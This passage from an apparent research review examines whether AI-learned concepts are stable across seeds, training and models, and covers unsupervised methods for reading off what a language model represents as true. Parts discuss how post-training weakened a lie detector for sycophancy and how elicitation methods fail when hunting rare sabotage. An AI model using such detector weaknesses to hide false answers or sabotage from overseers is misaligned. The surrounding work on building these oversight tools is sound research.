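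In the evidence so far, many common concepts reappear across seeds, sizes and data sets, but many rare ones don't. It is not yet known whether better methods would make the rare ones reappear consistently too.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

Like the grass detector, SAE entries can be stable but wrong. On Wang and colleagues' artificial data, standard SAEs had a match score of 0.57 with each other but only 0.48 with the true dictionary, because they shared some of their mistakes.

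High agreement can also come from how researchers set up the comparison. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed, which may partly explain earlier findings that the collection's dictionaries align across layers. Duplicate entries can inflate the score as well. When Choi and colleagues removed the term that separates similar entries, consistency on CLIP rose from 0.78 to 0.85, but 5,564 of the 12,288 entries were duplicates.

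*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) compared dictionaries from several types of sparse autoencoder (SAE). Agreement was strongest, at 0.81, between two L1-type dictionaries, but each used more than 5,000 active entries per vector, so neither had the sparsity that is supposed to make entries interpretable. Dictionaries that were actually sparse agreed at about 0.30, compared with 0.05 for random directions.

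Consistency is still worth measuring because, across the artificial data sets of Choi and colleagues, methods that were more consistent between seeds also recovered the true dictionary better, with a correlation of 0.90. They say this correlation doesn't establish recovery in any particular case. Low consistency can also be misleading. In the experiment with 160 entries for 80 true ones, most entries were correct even though the runs differed in which ones they included.

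### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Even a concept that appears in every SAE may change when developers train the model further, usually by fine-tuning it on example answers or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. One way to check is to apply the same SAE, unchanged, to the model before and after this training. *SAEPO* (2026) did this with Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, using reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. Of the 1,000 entries most often active before training, 94.3% to 97.1% were still in the top 1,000 afterwards, and the SAE still reconstructed the vectors well.

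These figures may understate the change. The most active entries are the common ones, which tend to be the most stable. A fixed dictionary also has no entry for a new concept. Good reconstruction makes a large new component unlikely, but a rare concept could appear without changing the average much.

Further training can also make existing concepts more or less active. Using a fixed SAE, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found that training strengthened entries related to format and weakened those related to content. Some of the most weakened entries responded to signs of faulty text, such as malformed characters and endless line breaks. An alarm threshold set before such training could therefore be wrong afterwards, even if the direction still meant the same thing.

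How much further training changes a model's concepts seems to depend on the type of training. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) trained a single sparse dictionary on the vectors of three versions of a model: the original, one fine-tuned on examples and one trained by reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning produced many entries that belonged mainly to the fine-tuned version. Reinforcement learning produced far fewer new entries and mostly changed how strongly the model used entries that all three versions shared. This pattern appeared in two Qwen models, but it depends on a learned dictionary, so it has the same weaknesses as other SAE results.

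Specific directions can move even when most common entries persist. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) used probes to compare how models represent different kinds of untruth, including sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, moved the direction for sycophantic lying away from those for other lies, and probes carried over less well between them. Ordinary post-training would therefore have made a lie detector trained on other kinds of lies worse at catching sycophancy.

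Similar directions don't guarantee similar effects, so *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) proposes testing the effects directly. It steers the post-trained model with the base model's direction associated with refusing harmful requests, then compares the effect with that of the post-trained model's own direction. Earlier work that it cites had shown only that a refusal direction from a post-trained model works in the base model. An engineer who wants to keep using a direction found before post-training needs it to transfer from the base model to the post-trained one.

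## Whether different systems arrive at the same concepts

Extracting a concept repeatedly from one model tests it under only one architecture and one set of training data. A stricter test is whether separately trained systems also learn the concept, even when they differ in design, training task and kind of input. If a language model trained only on text and DINOv2, which is trained only on images, both separate cups from knives, the distinction probably isn't a quirk of one network. It might come from the objects themselves, from the way people photograph and describe them, or from design choices that the two networks share.

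### Three hypotheses about convergence

AI alignment researcher John Wentworth developed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the world has short summaries that are useful for many purposes, and that many different learners will find them. If people and AI systems share these summaries, it may be easier to direct a system towards what people want. *Natural Abstractions*, a review of Wentworth's work by Erik, Leon and Lawrence, gives the example of a mouse fleeing from a cat. Noise soon obscures the effects of each of the cat's hairs moving, so the mouse has no use for them. The cat's position and direction matter to the mouse and to almost anything else nearby, so learners with different goals have reason to keep track of the same few facts.

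The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, predicts that neural networks' representations become more alike as the networks become larger and more capable, even if one learned from text and another from pictures. According to the hypothesis, the representations are converging on a single statistical model of reality. Measurements can show that similarity rises with capability, but it is much harder to show that the representations are converging on a model of reality and not on something else the networks have in common.

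*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2026 essay, makes the weaker claim that learners should reach similar concepts when they face similar data and pressures, and may diverge when the architecture or training changes. It draws an analogy with evolution. Sharks and dolphins look alike because both had to move quickly and efficiently through water. Squid hunt in the same water but have no spine, and their bodies took a different form.

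The hypotheses' predictions differ most clearly for learners unlike today's. Suppose engineers trained a system only on sonar recordings from a harbour. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, the system should still form many of the concepts that people use there. Under the convergent abstraction hypothesis, whether it does depends on how much its data and pressures resemble ours. Existing models rarely test this, because most learned from photographs and text that people made. As the essay points out, agreement among similar systems doesn't show that their concepts are features of the world. A reply posted under the essay objects that the pressures that matter, to predict well and to save time and memory, are nearly universal. If so, the weaker hypothesis would predict almost as much convergence as the stronger one.

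### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turned part of the natural abstraction hypothesis into a theorem. It concerns two learners, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about what they observe but may explain it with different latent variables, as in the bright-or-dull sensor example. The theorem gives the conditions under which Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever variable Bob uses.

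Her variable Λ has to meet two conditions on two parts of the observations, *X₁* and *X₂*:

- Mediation: once Λ is known, neither part gives any further information about the other, so *P*(*X₁*, *X₂* | Λ) = *P*(*X₁* | Λ)·*P*(*X₂* | Λ).
- Redundancy: each part alone determines the variable, so Λ = *f₁*(*X₁*) = *f₂*(*X₂*).

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Suppose *X₁* and *X₂* are photographs of the same cup, which is white or grey, and somebody picks a tablecloth at random for each.

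| Candidate variable | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| The cup's colour | Yes | Yes |
| The cup's colour and the first tablecloth | Yes | No: the second photograph doesn't show the first tablecloth |
| The first tablecloth | No: the photographs still have the cup's colour in common | No |

The theorem requires Bob's variable to satisfy only the mediation condition, so he may use the colour together with the first tablecloth. Alice can still compute the colour from it. The colour is all that the photographs have in common, so any variable that accounts for everything they have in common must contain it. Bob could also use the whole first photograph as his variable, or the whole second one. Alice can compute her variable in both cases only if each photograph alone determines it, which is the redundancy condition. Natural latents are therefore the only variables that Alice is guaranteed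 to be able to compute from any variable Bob may use.

Some sets of observations have no natural latent, and interesting natural latents are usually approximate, so Wentworth and Lorell extended the theorem to allow small errors. In one of their examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The bias satisfies mediation exactly. The side that comes up more often nearly satisfies redundancy, because if every bias is equally likely, the more common side differs between the two batches only about 1.8% of the time. A learner who knows the bias can almost always name the more common side, but one who knows only the more common side can't recover the bias.

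None of this removes the ambiguity of the rotated cup. If both photographs show a cup at the same position and brightness, then position and brightness together are a natural latent. The 45-degree mixtures *u₁* and *u₂* together are also a natural latent, since each pair determines the other. Alice and Bob must keep the same information, but they may divide it into different concepts. Erik and colleagues make a similar point about a spinning gear. Any small patch of the gear reveals its speed and temperature, and therefore every mixture of the two, and no theorem explains why learners would keep speed and temperature separate.

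Their review is older than Wentworth and Lorell's paper, which supplies proofs that the reviewers found missing, but other criticisms in the review still apply. One is that the result depends on how someone divides the observations into parts. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of zero, for example at 3 and 5 or at −5 and −3. Either position alone reveals the side, so the side is redundant. A physicist could equally describe the particles by their midpoint and the distance between them, which gives 4 and 2 in one case and −4 and 2 in the other. The distance doesn't reveal the side, so the side is no longer redundant, although the description contains the same information. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob agree on a division, which leaves open why two separately trained systems would agree on one.

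The theorem also places no limit on how hard a translation is to compute. If Bob stored the cup's colour in a form that no computer could decode in practice, his variable would still determine Alice's. Most importantly, no theorem shows that ordinary training leads networks to use natural latents. *The Plan*, a 2025 update on the research programme, describes natural latents as a first foothold, with the next still unknown. For now, the case for widespread convergence has to rest mainly on measurements of trained systems.

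### Two ways to measure similarity

To compare two networks, researchers give both the same inputs, or give pictures to one and the matching captions to the other, and then compare which inputs each network represents with similar vectors. They can't compare the two networks' vectors number by number because the vectors usually have different lengths and axes.

Neighbour overlap compares the *k* inputs closest to each input. If *N*(*i*) is the set of neighbours of input *i* in a given model, then over *n* inputs

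overlap = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*N*_A(*i*) ∩ *N*_B(*i*)| / *k*

The overlap is the fraction of an input's *k* nearest neighbours that are the same in both models. It is 1 if the neighbours always match. If the models have nothing in common, each neighbour in model A has a probability of *k*/(*n* − 1) of also being a neighbour in model B, where *n* is the number of inputs, and the expected overlap equals this probability. For ten neighbours among 1,001 inputs, it is 10/1,000, or 0.01.

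Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses every pair of inputs. For each model, researchers subtract the average vector and compute a matrix *K* of the dot products between all pairs of inputs. Then

CKA = ⟨*K*_A, *K*_B⟩ / (‖*K*_A‖ ‖*K*_B‖)

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and the denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. If each model represents each input as a single number, CKA is the squared correlation between the two models' numbers.

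The measures can give very different scores. Suppose two models each place six objects along a line:

| | Cup | Mug | Knife | Fork | Plate | Bowl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |

Every object has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the overlap for *k* = 1 is 1, compared with 0.2 by chance. But cups are closer to cutlery in one model and to crockery in the other, and CKA is only 0.25.

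### Whether models really converge

The original evidence came from 1,024 Wikipedia pictures with their captions, as Koepke, Zverev and colleagues recount in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026). Huh and colleagues measured how many of each item's 10 nearest neighbours were the same in a vision model and a language model, searching all layers for the best match. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with the vision models. CKA, another measure of similarity, showed only a weak trend.

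Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that a network's size can raise such scores without any real similarity. One cause is width, the number of values in a representation. They show that the chance level of CKA grows roughly in proportion to *d*/*n*, where *d* is the width and *n* is the number of inputs. For two sets of independent random vectors, it is about *d*/(*n* + *d*). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.43 for vectors of 768 numbers and 0.80 for vectors of 4,096. Real vectors vary mostly along fewer directions, so the effect on them is smaller. The chance level of neighbour overlap doesn't depend on width.

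When the similarity of two models is measured by their best-matching pair of layers, deeper models tend to score higher by chance because there are more pairs to search. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and two with 24 have 576. If each unrelated pair had a 1% chance of exceeding some score, independently of the others, the best pair would exceed it 76% of the time for the 12-layer models and 99.7% of the time for the 24-layer models. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the pairs are not independent, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

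To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the inputs of one model, so that each picture was paired with a random caption. They recomputed the score each time, including the search for the best layers, and set a threshold *c* that few of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

max(0, (*s* − *c*)/(1 − *c*))

so a raw score *s* of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20. After calibration, the growth of CKA with model size largely disappeared. Neighbour overlap between vision and language models remained, but the distances to those neighbours did not agree in the same way. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are near each other and not on the overall geometry.

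Koepke and colleagues then tested whether agreement on neighbours persists in a larger collection. They compared DINOv2 with OpenLlama, a language model with 3 billion parameters, and looked for the neighbours of the 1,024 Wikipedia items among as many as 15 million others. The share of the 10 nearest neighbours that the two models had in common fell from 13.5% to 0.8%, which is still far above chance. The share of items with the same nearest neighbour in both models fell from 5.8% to 0.1%.

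Koepke and colleagues explain the fall in agreement with pictures of cars. In a small collection, the only other car is the nearest neighbour in both models. In a large one, the vision model's nearest neighbour is a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same model of car. Large collections don't eliminate agreement by themselves, since pairs of models trained on the same kind of input continued to agree. Overlap between DINOv2 and OpenLlama also stayed stable when *k* was set to 1% of the collection's size, but that means 150,000 neighbours in a collection of 15 million. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the contents of each category differently. Neither stronger language models nor richer captions closed the gap, so short captions that leave out the pose can't be the whole explanation.

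*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected to the Aristotelian conclusion on other grounds. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them, so comparing them can't show whether the important difference is between local and global or between relations and distances. The researchers tested all four combinations. For global relations, they linked all of each model's inputs into one network with the shortest possible total length, called a minimum spanning tree, and counted the links that two models had in common. In the six-object example, each tree has five links and the models share three (cup–mug, knife–fork and plate–bowl), so the score is 0.60.

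To bring in distances, they reduced the weight of a shared neighbour or link when its scaled length differed between the models:

weight = exp(−|ln *D*_A − ln *D*_B| / *τ*)

After calibration, agreement on relations was robust and generally rose with capability, both locally and globally. As *τ* became smaller, agreement weakened at both scales and the trend with capability flattened. The same pattern appeared with video and text. These results suggest that distances matter more than whether the comparison is local or global, but the smallest values of *τ* set a very strict test. A link whose length differs by 1% keeps 99% of its weight at *τ* = 1, 37% at *τ* = 0.01 and practically none at *τ* = 0.0001. Separately trained networks would be unlikely to pass at the last of these values.

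In *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026), Shi, Han and colleagues argued that these studies reach conflicting conclusions because their tests differ in strength. Two models that agree on every distance must also agree on every neighbour, but the six-object models show that two models can agree on every neighbour and still differ on distances. Neighbour sets and spanning trees are harder to rank, since agreement on one doesn't guarantee agreement on the other. The paper arranges the tests in a lattice, a partial ordering in which any two members have a closest member above both and a closest member below both. The Platonic hypothesis is a claim about the top of this lattice, agreement on all distances, but its main evidence comes from neighbour overlap, near the bottom.

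Each spanning tree links every input to its nearest neighbour. In the vision and language models that Shi and colleagues studied, these links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared. In the six-object example, all three shared links are of this kind. The tree score therefore mostly repeats neighbour overlap with *k* = 1. The trees also shared more of the other links than expected by chance, but the researchers didn't establish that the number of these grows with model size.

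They attribute the fall that Koepke and colleagues found at least partly to scale, because ten neighbours cover a much smaller region in a larger collection. This fits both studies' finding that overlap stays stable when the neighbourhood is 1% of the collection. The remaining disagreement is about what convergence means. An overlap of 0.008 is strong evidence against convergence if it requires the same fine structure, but matters little if it requires only the same broad groups.

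Their criticism of the calibrated CKA results is more consequential. The chance level of the best layer pair rises with the number of directions along which a model's vectors vary, so calibration can lower some models' scores more than others'. Suppose a larger model raises the best raw score from 0.60 to 0.65, but the threshold rises from 0.40 to 0.55. The calibrated score then falls from 0.33 to 0.22. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85, and Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from the features of single models, without comparing any two. When they fixed the layer in advance, at mid depth or at the end, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign. The trend may therefore have disappeared because of the layer search, and global convergence remains an open question.

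Shi and colleagues call their view the lattice representation hypothesis. One of its claims is that studies disagree because they use different tests. This is more of a framework than a prediction, since few results could refute it. A second claim, which is easier to test, is that the training procedure and objective determine which tests separately trained models reliably pass. Planned experiments confirmed the main predictions in two simple theoretical models, but several predictions failed on trained networks that didn't meet the theorems' assumptions.

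### From similar representations to the same concepts

Even if researchers agreed that two models had similar representations, they would still need to explain why. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found an average CKA of 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between models with random weights. The random models had learned nothing, so their similarity must come from their shared architecture, the shared inputs or the chance level of CKA. The paper attributes much of the similarity between trained models to architecture as well. A high CKA is therefore weak evidence of shared learning without a baseline from untrained networks. Training could still have a common effect, because it could replace one kind of similarity with another.

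Architecture also mattered in Li, Ma and colleagues' *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026). They trained networks of the same design to predict what a simulated robot would see after an action, but each network received its images through a different frozen image model. They used neighbour overlap to compare each predictor with one that used a small DINOv2. In most tasks, the predictors using SigLIP or a masked autoencoder became more similar to the DINOv2 predictor during training. The predictor using ResNet, an older convolutional network, did not, although it had the same training task and environments. This result favours the convergent abstraction hypothesis, since the same pressure produced convergence only with some architectures. But the ResNet predictor was also the worst planner in four of the five environments, so it may simply have learned less.

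Shared data are harder to rule out as an explanation. The photographs and text on the web come from people with similar interests, who photograph and name the same things. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found that different models' vectors for English words agreed more closely for more common words. They suggest that error in a word's vector falls with the square root of the word's frequency, so a word 100 times rarer would have ten times the error. When researchers retrained sparse autoencoders on one model, the autoencoders' rare dictionary entries were also the least stable. Both results suggest that a common concept such as "cup" is more likely to recur across systems than one that seldom appears in the data.

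Bangachev and colleagues propose that models agree because they encode the same sparse table of objects and attributes. A white cup and a grey cup share many attributes, so any good model places them close together. One model may give colour more weight than another, which changes the distances but leaves many neighbours the same. They trained sparse autoencoders on several models and found that the sparse codes often agreed better between vision and language than the original vectors did. This is some of the most direct evidence for shared concepts, although using one autoencoder design also pushes every model's codes towards having few active entries.

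Models can have similar representations because they make the same mistake. Two networks that both detect grass instead of cows could give every picture the same nearest neighbours, for an overlap of 1. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, representations were most similar on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that no measure of this kind can settle what a representation is about. They draw on a problem the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about causal theories of meaning. Suppose a state in the brain occurs whenever a person sees a dog, and also when the person sees a horse in poor light. The state might represent dogs, with the horse as an error, or it might correctly represent "dog or horse in poor light". Its causes alone don't determine which reading is correct. Finding the same pattern of responses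 in a second brain doesn't help, because both readings apply there too. Landau and Keren suggest looking at what a system uses the state for, since an error is then a case in which the state fails to serve that purpose. Their objection is strongest against the claim that models converge on reality itself. An engineer who only wants to transfer a cup detector from one model to another doesn't need to settle what the representation is about.

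Two systems' concepts can also match on ordinary inputs but differ on slightly altered ones. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* gives the example of image classifiers that agree with people about photographs of apples. A search can find a tiny change to such a photograph that makes the classifier confidently label it a toaster, even though it still looks like an apple to a person. The essay also describes work by Fort and colleagues, who trained classifiers on several resolutions of each picture at once. Changing those classifiers' answers required changes that made sense to people, such as adding spikes and green skin to turn an elephant into a dinosaur. This training brought the classifiers' concepts closer to human ones. The ordinary classifiers' accuracy on natural photographs had not revealed the gap.

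A more informative comparison would use inputs to which only one of the candidate concepts applies, such as pictures of cows on beaches and of empty meadows. Researchers would have to suspect that the networks are using grass before they would know to include these pictures.

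## Picking out one intended concept without labels

A system may have learned the right concept without anyone knowing which of its internal features represents it. This matters most for truth, because an engineer who could read off whether a language model represents a statement as true could compare that with what the model writes and catch some of its false answers. A linear probe trained on labelled statements can help with questions that people can answer, but nobody can label the answers to questions that are too hard for people. Researchers have therefore tried to find the feature using relations that truth must satisfy, such as the rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

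### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS). It is now a historical method, tested on models such as T5 and GPT-J that are far weaker than today's, but later work mostly responds to it. CCS takes a list of yes-or-no questions and a language model whose weights stay fixed:

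1. Write out each question twice, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one of the two texts is true.
2. Run the model on both texts and record its internal vectors.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the clearest difference within each pair would be the last word.
4. Train a linear probe to turn the two vectors into probabilities, *p₊* and *p₋*, that each text is true.
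5. Answer "yes" if the average of *p₊* and 1 − *p₋* is above 0.5.

The probe minimises a loss that contains no labels, averaged over all pairs:

loss = [*p₊* − (1 − *p₋*)]² + min(*p₊*, *p₋*)²

If the probe gives a statement a probability of 0.9 and its negation 0.2, they add up to 1.1 instead of 1, so the first term is 0.1² = 0.01. The second term penalises lack of confidence and is 0.2² = 0.04, which makes the total loss 0.05. Both terms are necessary. Without the second term, a probe that always answered 0.5 would have a loss of 0 because its answers are perfectly consistent; the second term raises that to 0.25. A probe that always answered 0 would have a loss of 0 on the second term, but the first gives it a loss of 1.

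Across ten sets of questions and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. CCS may be able to find what a model knows when its output is wrong, but this experiment is limited evidence for that. They noticed that correctly answered questions at the start had a similar effect on the models, so the unusual format may have caused the drop. They also didn't test models that were lying.

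Burns and colleagues called truth a salient feature. A feature is salient to a method if the method finds it easily, often because the feature accounts for much of the variation in the model's vectors. They found a direction without the CCS loss by subtracting the two vectors in each pair and taking the first principal component, the direction along which the differences varied most. This gave 70.1% accuracy, almost as good as CCS, which suggests that most of the accuracy comes from using paired texts and that the consistency loss adds little.

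### Other features that satisfy the same loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the loss is not specific to truth. Their paper is also dated, but its main argument doesn't depend on the models they used. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, a probe can output *p₊* = 1 and *p₋* = 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question. For "Are cats reptiles?", the animal probe answers "yes" and a truth probe answers "no", but both have zero loss.

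A second theorem covers probes that give probabilities between 0 and 1. Replacing both probabilities for a question with one minus their value reverses the answer. In the earlier example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The inconsistency is still 0.01, but the confidence term falls from 0.04 to 0.01 because the original loss favours low probabilities for no good reason. Farquhar and colleagues corrected this bias, and reversing any selection of answers leaves the corrected loss unchanged.

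These theorems show that the unwanted probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them, since that depends on selection preferences. Farquhar and colleagues therefore added competing features to the prompts and checked which feature the probes learned, mostly using Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model.

In the simplest test, the task was to say whether a film review was positive. Each prompt ended with "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Two standard methods, principal components and clustering, separated the prompts by the added word instead. CCS's results depended on the random seed, and for many seeds it detected the added word perfectly.

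A second test added a character's opinion, also chosen at random, as in "Alice thinks it is positive". All the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than the tone of the review. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probe may only detect whether Alice's word matches the word at the end of the prompt. In a third test, the prompt showed Alice correctly identifying the topics of texts, except that she was always wrong about companies because she disliked capitalism. It did not give her answer for the final example. For texts about companies, nearly half the CCS seeds gave the answer Alice would have given, while the other unsupervised methods mostly gave the correct one. Probes trained with labels worked well in all these experiments, so the vectors still contained the correct answer.

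A better test of consistency might exclude such features. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) instead groups similar pairs and normalises each group separately to weaken distracting features. The paper concedes that once the "Yes" and "No" endings are gone, the next most salient feature needn't be knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to persist with other methods, because representing what many different people believe helps a model predict internet text. A conspiracy theorist's beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own. Burns had suggested that there would be only a few such truth-like features, so people could list them and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, since separate features for political groups, cultures and famous people would all help with prediction.

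### Labels that predict each other

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use the language model itself to judge which answers belong together. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), looks for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. The score of a set is

*U* = *α* Σᵢ ln *P*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

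Here *xᵢ* is an example, *yᵢ* is its proposed label, and the sum is called mutual predictability. Suppose the examples are four worked solutions to arithmetic problems. If the labels match whether each solution is correct, the model might give each label a probability of 0.9 after reading the other three labelled solutions, for a sum of 4 ln 0.9 = −0.42. If the labels follow no pattern, each might get 0.5, for a sum of −2.77. The labels would also be easy to predict if every solution were labelled "true", so the score subtracts a penalty for contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one problem as true.

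It would take far too long to try every combination of labels for thousands of examples, so ICM builds up a good one gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick an example and give it the label that the model finds most probable after reading the other labelled examples.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent pair of labels for the two examples and choose the pair with the best score.
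4. Keep the change if it raises *U*. If it lowers *U* by Δ, keep it with probability exp(−Δ/*T*), where the "temperature" *T* falls from 10 towards 0.01.
5. Return to step 2.

Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape from a poor start. With the published settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept at first and a 2% chance after 1,000 steps. The explicit repair in step 3 is needed because the penalty for contradictions is weak. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, so a pair lowers the score by 2 points. With the usual *α* of 50, reducing a single label's probability from 0.90 to 0.86 lowers the score by at least as much.

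Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama models on the labels. They trained comparison models on the benchmark's correct answers or, for Alpaca, on human annotators' labels.

| Task | Accuracy with ICM labels | Accuracy with comparison labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution correct? (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct answers) |
| Is this claim true? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct answers) |
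| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% (human annotators) |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct answers) |

People guessed bloggers' sex with only about 60% accuracy, so on that task ICM recovered an ability that the model would not have learned from human labels. Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched an assistant trained with production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. The scores came from another of Anthropic's reward models, so this result is weaker evidence than the results on benchmarks with known answers.

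ICM can pick out one intended concept, which CCS can't, because ICM's prompts name the concept. Wen and colleagues give the example of two comparisons, each also written in reverse: "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests". Labeling both as true and their reversals as false is consistent, but so is the opposite labeling. The model picks the first labeling because of how people use the word "harmless" in its training text.

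This also limits the method to concepts that the model already connects with the prompt. To show this, Wen and colleagues made pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and defined that poem as the better one. They prompted the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, since nothing in the poems or the prompt indicated that the sun was the criterion. The model surely had the concept "mentions the sun", but didn't connect it with being a good poem.

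### Where the answers come from

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains ICM and similar methods as a search for labels that are jointly probable under the pretrained model. If the model gives a first label a probability of 0.5, and a second one 0.9 after reading the first, the pair has a probability of 0.45, which takes about 1.2 bits to describe. If the second label had a probability of 0.1 instead, the pair would take 4.3 bits. Coherent labels therefore have short descriptions. Qiu and colleagues prove that penalising long descriptions gives the best worst-case guarantee when some labelled examples are also available and the model's probabilities are as close as possible to the process that produces the right answers. They consider the whole pipeline semi-supervised, because pretraining on human text has already supplied the supervision.

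The theory suggests that ICM may fail when people often repeat a mistake consistently, because labels that follow the mistake may then have a shorter description than the true ones. The result on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, shows that this doesn't always happen, perhaps because the web also contains many corrections of them. A mistake that nobody has corrected would be a harder test.

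Several results show that coherence matters separately from accuracy. Wen and colleagues randomly flipped some correct labels until the set was exactly as accurate as ICM's, and models prompted with it did clearly worse than models prompted with ICM's labels. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) repeated the comparison on four data sets about people's opinions and preferences. ICM's labels did better on all four, by about eight points on two surveys. On one of those surveys, the equally accurate but less coherent labels were no better than having no examples. Random errors make it hard to tell which rule the labels follow. But coherence should help a model learn a wrong rule just as well, so these results don't show that a coherent set of labels follows the intended rule.

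ICM's particular score may not be essential. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026) tested simpler methods that don't calculate mutual predictability. One of them repeatedly labels the examples, using each round's labels as the prompt for the next, and it was about as accurate as ICM with much less computation. The researchers warn that such methods may fail where human beliefs are consistent and salient but wrong. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei used ICM for moral judgements, and it outperformed both the pretrained models and chatbots on three benchmarks. Because the benchmarks consist of human judgements, these scores show agreement with common moral opinion, which may be what a user wants but isn't the same as truth.

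### Stress tests with competing concepts

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual benchmarks are too easy for these methods. In most of them, truth is the most salient feature, about half the examples are true, and every question has an answer. The researchers built data sets without these properties and tested CCS, principal components and the simpler relabelling method, but not ICM itself. They also tested "easy-to-hard" probes, which were trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger and then applied to harder questions.

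They first added irrelevant features to arithmetic solutions. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of the solutions, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation mostly lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense by less than 2. Another test used statements from a fact-checking website, labeled for both accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was accurate, every method except some combinations of many probes gave answers that matched political leaning better than accuracy. Naming the concept in the prompt, which is how ICM distinguishes "harmless" from its opposite, was evidently not enough to pick it out here.

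Unbalanced data caused problems less consistently. CCS worked as well as usual when every arithmetic solution in its training data was wrong, but clearly worse when every one was right. The more practical test used sequences of computer commands that were nearly all safe, as they would be in a search for rare sabotage. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, no unsupervised method ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one more than 75% of the time. The easy-to-hard probe reached 87% with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model but only 67% with an 8-billion-parameter one.

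The third test mixed arithmetic with political value statements, which have no agreed truth value. A good method should give the political statements middling scores and give extreme scores only to arithmetic. Some methods ranked right solutions above wrong ones more than 80% of the time, but all of them spread their scores almost as widely over the political statements as over the arithmetic. An engineer who trusted the confident answers would therefore accept many with no factual basis.

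Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. One combines many unsupervised probes in the hope that some track the right concept, and the other adds labels from easy questions. Both helped in some tests, but neither was reliable. Some of their data sets are artificial, and they didn't test methods that fine-tune the whole model, so ICM with fine-tuning might do better. Still, the failures would be hard to notice in real use, because people use these methods when they have no correct answers to check the results against.

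### Letters in an unknown alphabet

Truth is hard to pick out partly because so many other features satisfy the same rules. In *The Ungrounded Alignment Problem*, Pickett, Nain and colleagues (2025) study a case with much more specific rules. They ask how a designer could build a system that reacts to a concept without knowing how that concept will appear to the system's sensors. For example, a designer might not yet know whether a robot will have a camera or sonar, but still want it to react to litter.

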